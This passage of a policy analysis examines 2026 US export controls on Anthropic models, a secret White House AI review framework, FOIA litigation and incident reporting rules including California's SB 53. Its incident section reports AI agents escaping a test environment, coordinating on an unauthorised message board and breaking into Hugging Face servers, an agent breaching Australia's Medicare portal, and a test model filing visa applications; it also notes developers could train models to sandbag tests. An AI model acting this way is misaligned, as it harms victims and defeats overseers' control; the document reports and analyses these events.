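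The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, under a rule that treats releasing technology to them as an export to their home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question "releases" the model. Commerce could reply that a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on a huge number of the first model's answers. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though programmers can work backwards from the program to its source code.

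Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for Commerce, which is that some individual answers, such as those that would help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. He considers the legal framework at least plausible. That argument would support blocking dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole.

The letter's scope is hard to reconcile with its legal basis. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the security risk but no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

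Commerce also relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. According to the text on FindLaw, those controls apply to technology that the government has already identified through a process that includes notice and comment. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office and signed by two Democrats and two Republicans, asks whether the department followed the required process. Kessler's testimony about how BIS usually issues letters doesn't fully answer that question, because BIS could follow its usual practice without anyone having properly identified the models as an emerging technology.

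Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes. No court has ruled on the dispute, so Commerce could use the same legal theory again.

### Politics and equal treatment

There are good reasons to suspect that politics played a part. Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". After the letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Pentagon's break with the company. Rozenshtein also cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

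However, an administration official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos, and the government did soon restrict a competitor. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. By the next day, access to the leading models varied a good deal:

| Model | What the government had done | Which customers had access |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Imposed a licence requirement | None |
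| Mythos 5 | Imposed a licence requirement, then exempted some users | Approved US organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit the release | Approved partners |
| GPT-5.5 | Nothing comparable | The general public |

OpenAI's experience makes it less likely that the whole dispute was a campaign against Anthropic. It doesn't show that the government treated the two companies equally, since OpenAI received a request before a general release and Anthropic received a legal order after one. The government may have had a sincere security concern and still have lost patience with Anthropic sooner than it would have with a company it liked. That is consistent with talks becoming easier once Amodei stepped back. To go further, an investigator would need the officials' messages from 11 and 12 June and the evidence they had at the time.

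### Consultation, enforcement or bargaining

The tests and warnings before 9 June were informal consultation. The letter of 12 June was a legal order, but it was not enforcement in the usual sense, because officials had not accused Anthropic of breaking an export rule. From then on, the two sides bargained. Anthropic wanted its models back before its planned stock market listing, and the government wanted more control over future releases.

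Officials went from a phone call to nearly the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid in less than four and a half hours, if the Anthropic source's timing is right. They had few intermediate measures. For example, they could not fine a developer for declining to pause a release, because no law required it to pause.

The government acted fast, which would have been valuable if the weakness had been as serious as Sacks believed, but this left little time to compare Fable with other models. The remedy also suited the danger poorly, because even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the same bypass. A better emergency power, which Congress would have to create, might let officials suspend a model for a few days. Access would then return unless officials had given the developer their evidence and an independent tester had confirmed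 the danger.

Kessler told the committee that BIS could restrict the models of developers who ignore the voluntary route in the June executive order, and that companies now knew this. Using export controls to make companies take part in a voluntary programme closely fits Noah's definition of arm-twisting. It also supports the early forecast that the programme would become compulsory in practice. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

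Wu's defence of agency threats applies reasonably well to a new and fast-changing danger like this one, but he would expect the government to replace private letters with rules. Kessler predicted more rules on releasing frontier models, though he told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Officials were only partly accountable for the decision. Lutnick signed the letters himself, so Congress knew whom to question, and Kessler had to answer for it in public within about five weeks. But he declined to confirm whether Jassy had contacted the White House, and the customers who lost access had no part in the talks.

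### Amazon's conflicting interests

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to Anthropic's models, but also develops competing models. Taking Fable off the market could therefore help Amazon's model business while reducing the value of its investment and its cloud revenue. As a large cloud provider, Amazon also had reason to worry about cyberattacks on itself and its customers.

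The public evidence doesn't suggest that Amazon set out to hurt a competitor. Amazon told Anthropic about the weakness, Jassy raised concerns about every developer's models, and other companies also called the government. Some of this evidence comes from people familiar with Amazon, who had reason to present the company favourably. But Amazon had $13 billion at stake, so seeking a worldwide shutdown would have been a strange risk.

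Officials should still be careful with a warning from a company in Amazon's position. Amazon had both the expertise to find the weakness and a commercial interest in what happened next, as will many of the companies best able to test a competitor's model. Officials shouldn't ignore such warnings, but before they decide, they could record the company's financial interests, give the developer the full report, and have CAISI try to reproduce the finding on several models. Anthropic had compared Fable with at least one other public model by the evening of 12 June, so a first check need not take long.

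## What the public is told about AI consultations

The dispute over Fable 5 ended with private letters between one company and one department. Meanwhile, officials were writing general terms for reviewing frontier models before release, as the executive order of 2 June required. They finished by the deadline of 1 August 2026, but the public still has not seen the terms.

Regulators don't usually keep the rules for consultation secret, even when the consultation is informal. The FDA keeps each Pre-Submission confidential but publishes its guidance on how Pre-Submissions work. Although bank examiners can't reveal their findings, the OCC's manual on when to make them is public. NHTSA has published every version of its standing order.

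### Who has seen the framework

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it. The official added that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" information to the public just because it was unclassified.

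The next day officials went through the framework with companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of smaller companies. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) adds Google. But Nolan's source said only a handful of companies attended, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The White House held more than one meeting that day, so the sources may have attended different ones. None of these accounts mentions an independent researcher or a public-interest group, the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted included.

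### What reporters learned

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed, many of them quoted in Axios' *Scoop*. Their accounts go further than the official texts:

| | Official texts | Accounts from people briefed | Still unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Any definition of those terms |
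| Who reviews | The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered | Officials from several offices | Who makes the final judgement, and what follows a bad result |
| Handling | Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access | The requirements themselves |
| Trusted partners | The government can help choose them | Nothing definite | Names and criteria |

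The first row may contain a discrepancy, because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which the order's cyber threshold leaves out. If the leaked wording is accurate, the framework may cover more models than the order suggests, or the two tests may apply together. People who attended the briefing complained that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition.

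Axios' sources also did not say whose employees the limit on access applied to. Nolan took them to be the developer's staff. If the sources meant government employees, the limit would be an ordinary precaution against leaks.

Axios' sources also described a clause under which nothing in the framework would restrict an open model after its release. This may change, because officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell.

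### Which parts need to be secret

Mitchell reports two defences of the secrecy: national security, and the fact that the document is still evolving.

Security is a strong reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold, and published tests could guide attackers. Even some critics accept this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

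The argument that the framework is still evolving is much weaker. NHTSA has changed its standing order three times, and companies and the public could read each version. Outside comments would also be especially useful on a draft that officials expect to revise.

Trade secrets and candour are better reasons for keeping what developers tell the government confidential than for hiding the terms of the consultation. A company might hold back its model's weaknesses if it expected a competitor to read about them, but publishing the length of a review gives it much less reason to be guarded.

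Officials could publish the procedure, a blank copy of the confidentiality agreement, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners without revealing any test questions or customers' names. The procedure would include who decides that a model is covered and how a developer can dispute that decision.

Statistics would need more care. If the government reported that one of the three models it reviewed in a quarter had needed changes, outsiders could probably guess which one, because there are so few developers. Annual totals would make guessing harder, and would still show whether reviews ever led to changes or whether officials had rejected any proposed partners.

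### Objections from different sides

Safety advocates mostly want the review to exist but object that outsiders can't judge it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stronger federal rules, argued in a post that Nolan quotes that a rulebook can't protect the public if nobody outside the tech companies has read it. Stan reported that in September the group and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations from the left and right in asking the White House to publish the framework.

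Smaller companies that work with open weights complained to Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit a model. Exclusion could spare them obstacles that the leading companies face, but they could also lose customers who prefer reviewed models. Publishing the framework wouldn't change these effects, but companies would at least know whether they could apply.

Some opponents of regulation say the framework amounts to unofficial licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The order's text doesn't support this, but the head of BIS has told Congress that his agency could restrict the models of developers who ignore the voluntary route. Thierer's description would be fair if officials had used that power, or the threat of it, to delay a release. The records that could show whether they did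 are among those the government is withholding.

### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed FOIA requests on 7 August with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and BIS. In its *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court on 1 September, the group said it wanted the framework's text, the participants' identities, the terms on which they took part, and the criteria for access, but not the classified tests or thresholds.

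It had also asked the agencies to treat the requests as urgent. FOIA gives an agency ten days to decide whether to do so. More than three weeks later, none of the four had agreed, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources".

Long waits for public records are normal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Department of Education averaged 171 days to complete a simple request in the 2025 fiscal year. At that pace, Protect Democracy would have had an answer in late January 2027 at the earliest. The group argued that this would be too late to matter, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release could bring new decisions under rules that outsiders cannot read.

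The lawsuit produced faster replies. In mid-September the science office released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

On 15 September the two sides told the court that they had narrowed the request to four categories, covering the framework's text, its legal authority, its trusted partners and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse through which the government and companies share information about software vulnerabilities.

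Despite that agreement, the government declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Its letter of 30 October listed 30 records with 60 pages in total. It withheld all of them in full, on the ground that no part could reasonably be separated and released. With the letter came a "Vaughn index", a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises its contents:

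| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a cybersecurity statute; internal deliberation and advice |
| Draft of the executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and advice |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners to AI developers | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the same statute; confidential business information |

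Although the index is a refusal to disclose, it is one of the most informative official documents about the review. It shows that the framework is only seven pages long and that, five weeks before finishing it, officials began telling developers which partners could have early access to a covered model.

#### How strong the government's claims are

The claim looks strongest for the partners' names. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists, which the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* decision probably protects. But that reason wouldn't justify withholding the criteria for choosing partners, if officials have written any down.

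Courts often protect material like the legal discussion in the draft order, because officials need frank advice from their lawyers. Withholding it leaves the public without any explanation of the framework's legal basis, but the government could publish a short statement of its authority without releasing the lawyers' exchanges.

The claim is weakest for the framework itself. FOIA's national security exemption applies only to records that officials have properly classified, and the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified, though the official may have been speaking imprecisely. The government can also classify a document after someone requests it, but only under strict conditions. The cybersecurity statute mainly protects threat information that companies share with the government, and a framework that the government wrote hardly fits that description.

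That leaves the exemption for internal deliberation, which also covers some communications with the president. It protects a finished policy less than the drafts and arguments behind it. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge ordered the government to release an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely as policy. Officials have gone further here by showing the framework to companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told Mitchell that final decisions like this one are "textbook public records".

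The government could reply that a voluntary framework doesn't decide anything and that some passages describe classified tests. But the order itself sets out the review's basic structure, so at least part of the seven-page document is very likely fit for release. A judge could read the document in private and decide which parts to withhold. No court had reported a ruling on the exemptions by early December.

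### What CAISSI still publishes

The government's own test results have also become harder to find. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI, as it was then called, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The reported reason for the pause should have weakened once the framework was complete, but in November ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

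On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, and they updated it in August. A CAISI report on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, includes figures from 17 July. NIST also lists an item about GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August, guidance on preparing for incidents, and a draft guide open for comment until February. These publications concern Chinese models or general methods. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test Kimi K3. The public hears much less about unreleased American models, which only the developer and its chosen testers can examine.

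The Kimi assessment also shows that testers can publish results without giving away the test. NIST (2026) reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models already on the market. It also gave the computing limit and warned that the network had no active defenders. These details would not enable anyone to pass the test, but they help readers judge the result. For example, one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

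Members of Congress have asked about the change. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked why officials had blocked the center from publishing assessments and why it had reportedly removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies. He also asked whether the center would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, since it had reportedly dropped those findings from its latest reports. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the center to publish such evaluations "as appropriate".

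Khanna asked for a reply by 1 September, but a letter from a member of the minority party can't compel one. In August The Next Web counted two Senate letters and three House letters in the wider argument over AI companies' safety, but no hearing or subpoena. In November the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

### When a model causes an incident

Some of the most detailed public information about dangerous AI behaviour has come from companies. In July, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. According to Protect Democracy, the two organisations worked from about 1,300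 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

Protect Democracy contrasts this with the government's silence, and the contrast is partly fair. Within about six weeks, the public had two accounts of what went wrong and could compare them. But OpenAI chose to publish and decided whom to invite, and the victim was a technology company that could analyse the attack itself.

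The Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had in June breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay in reporting even a minor breach can matter, because the government would have wanted to check the portal at once.

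One of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The company told the department on 8 October and published a report on several incidents the next day. It didn't name the systems involved, so the public learned about the visa forms from a State Department official, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The official added that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any agency's systems.

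It isn't clear when either company discovered what its model had done. Anthropic may have missed the May application until October because its monitoring was weak, or found it in May and been slow to disclose it. A useful incident report would therefore give the date of discovery as well as the date of the incident.

On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that companies had a national security obligation to report and fix security incidents involving their models. It named no penalty or means of enforcement. In the disclosure inequality, such a demand adds to L, what a company loses by hiding an incident, only if companies expect officials to punish them some other way. After June, they may well expect that. But a threat of export controls is a poor substitute for a known fine, because a company can't tell whether the threat applies to a few mistaken web forms or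 only to a serious attack.

The demand also doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the US government will learn more. A company could report an incident to the task force without telling a foreign victim, and the task force could keep the report to itself.

### The September pledge

In September, six companies promised the White House audits and internal controls, which could give the public another source of information. But ABC News reported that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the pledge. The public doesn't know who will choose the auditors, whether the government will see their findings, or what happens if a company fails an audit.

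In the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, reporters and lawmakers could notice that a model had come out without a safety report because Google had made public promises about safety reporting. They couldn't notice a missing internal control in the same way. A promise to publish each audit's scope, date and main conclusions would be easier to check, even if the auditors kept the details of a weakness private until the company had fixed it.

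### What California requires

California has gone further by putting disclosure duties into law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places most of its duties on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Some of the information goes to the public and some only to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

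| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company's framework for managing catastrophic risks | The public | Reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days |
| A report on each new frontier model | The public | By the time of release |
| Summaries of catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models | The state | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
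| Critical safety incidents | The state | Within 15 days of discovery |
| A summary of reported incidents, without names | The public | Every year from 2027 |

If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports or the internal-use summaries, so a journalist can't get them through a records request. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

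Californian law requires published model reports to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which it used outside evaluators. The public could therefore learn more about the testing of an American model from these reports than from the federal government, at least if companies count government testers as outside evaluators. But the developer writes the summary and may leave out findings it considers too sensitive.

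SB 53 limits that discretion in a way that would also suit the federal framework. A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must tell readers what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The law's weakness is its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Apart from cases of death or injury, it mainly covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The visa applications would almost certainly fall outside this definition, and on the known facts the Medicare breach would too. The Hugging Face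 attack is a closer case because the agents escaped their test environment, but whether it qualifies would depend on whether they deceived OpenAI and how much additional catastrophic risk the deception showed.

The federal demand of 9 October appears to cover more kinds of incident than SB 53 but has no stated penalty. SB 53 has deadlines and fines but would not cover many of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026. Even for incidents that qualify, Californians will see only combined figures without companies' names. A reader might learn that developers reported three incidents in a year, but not which models were involved or whether the companies had fixed the problems.
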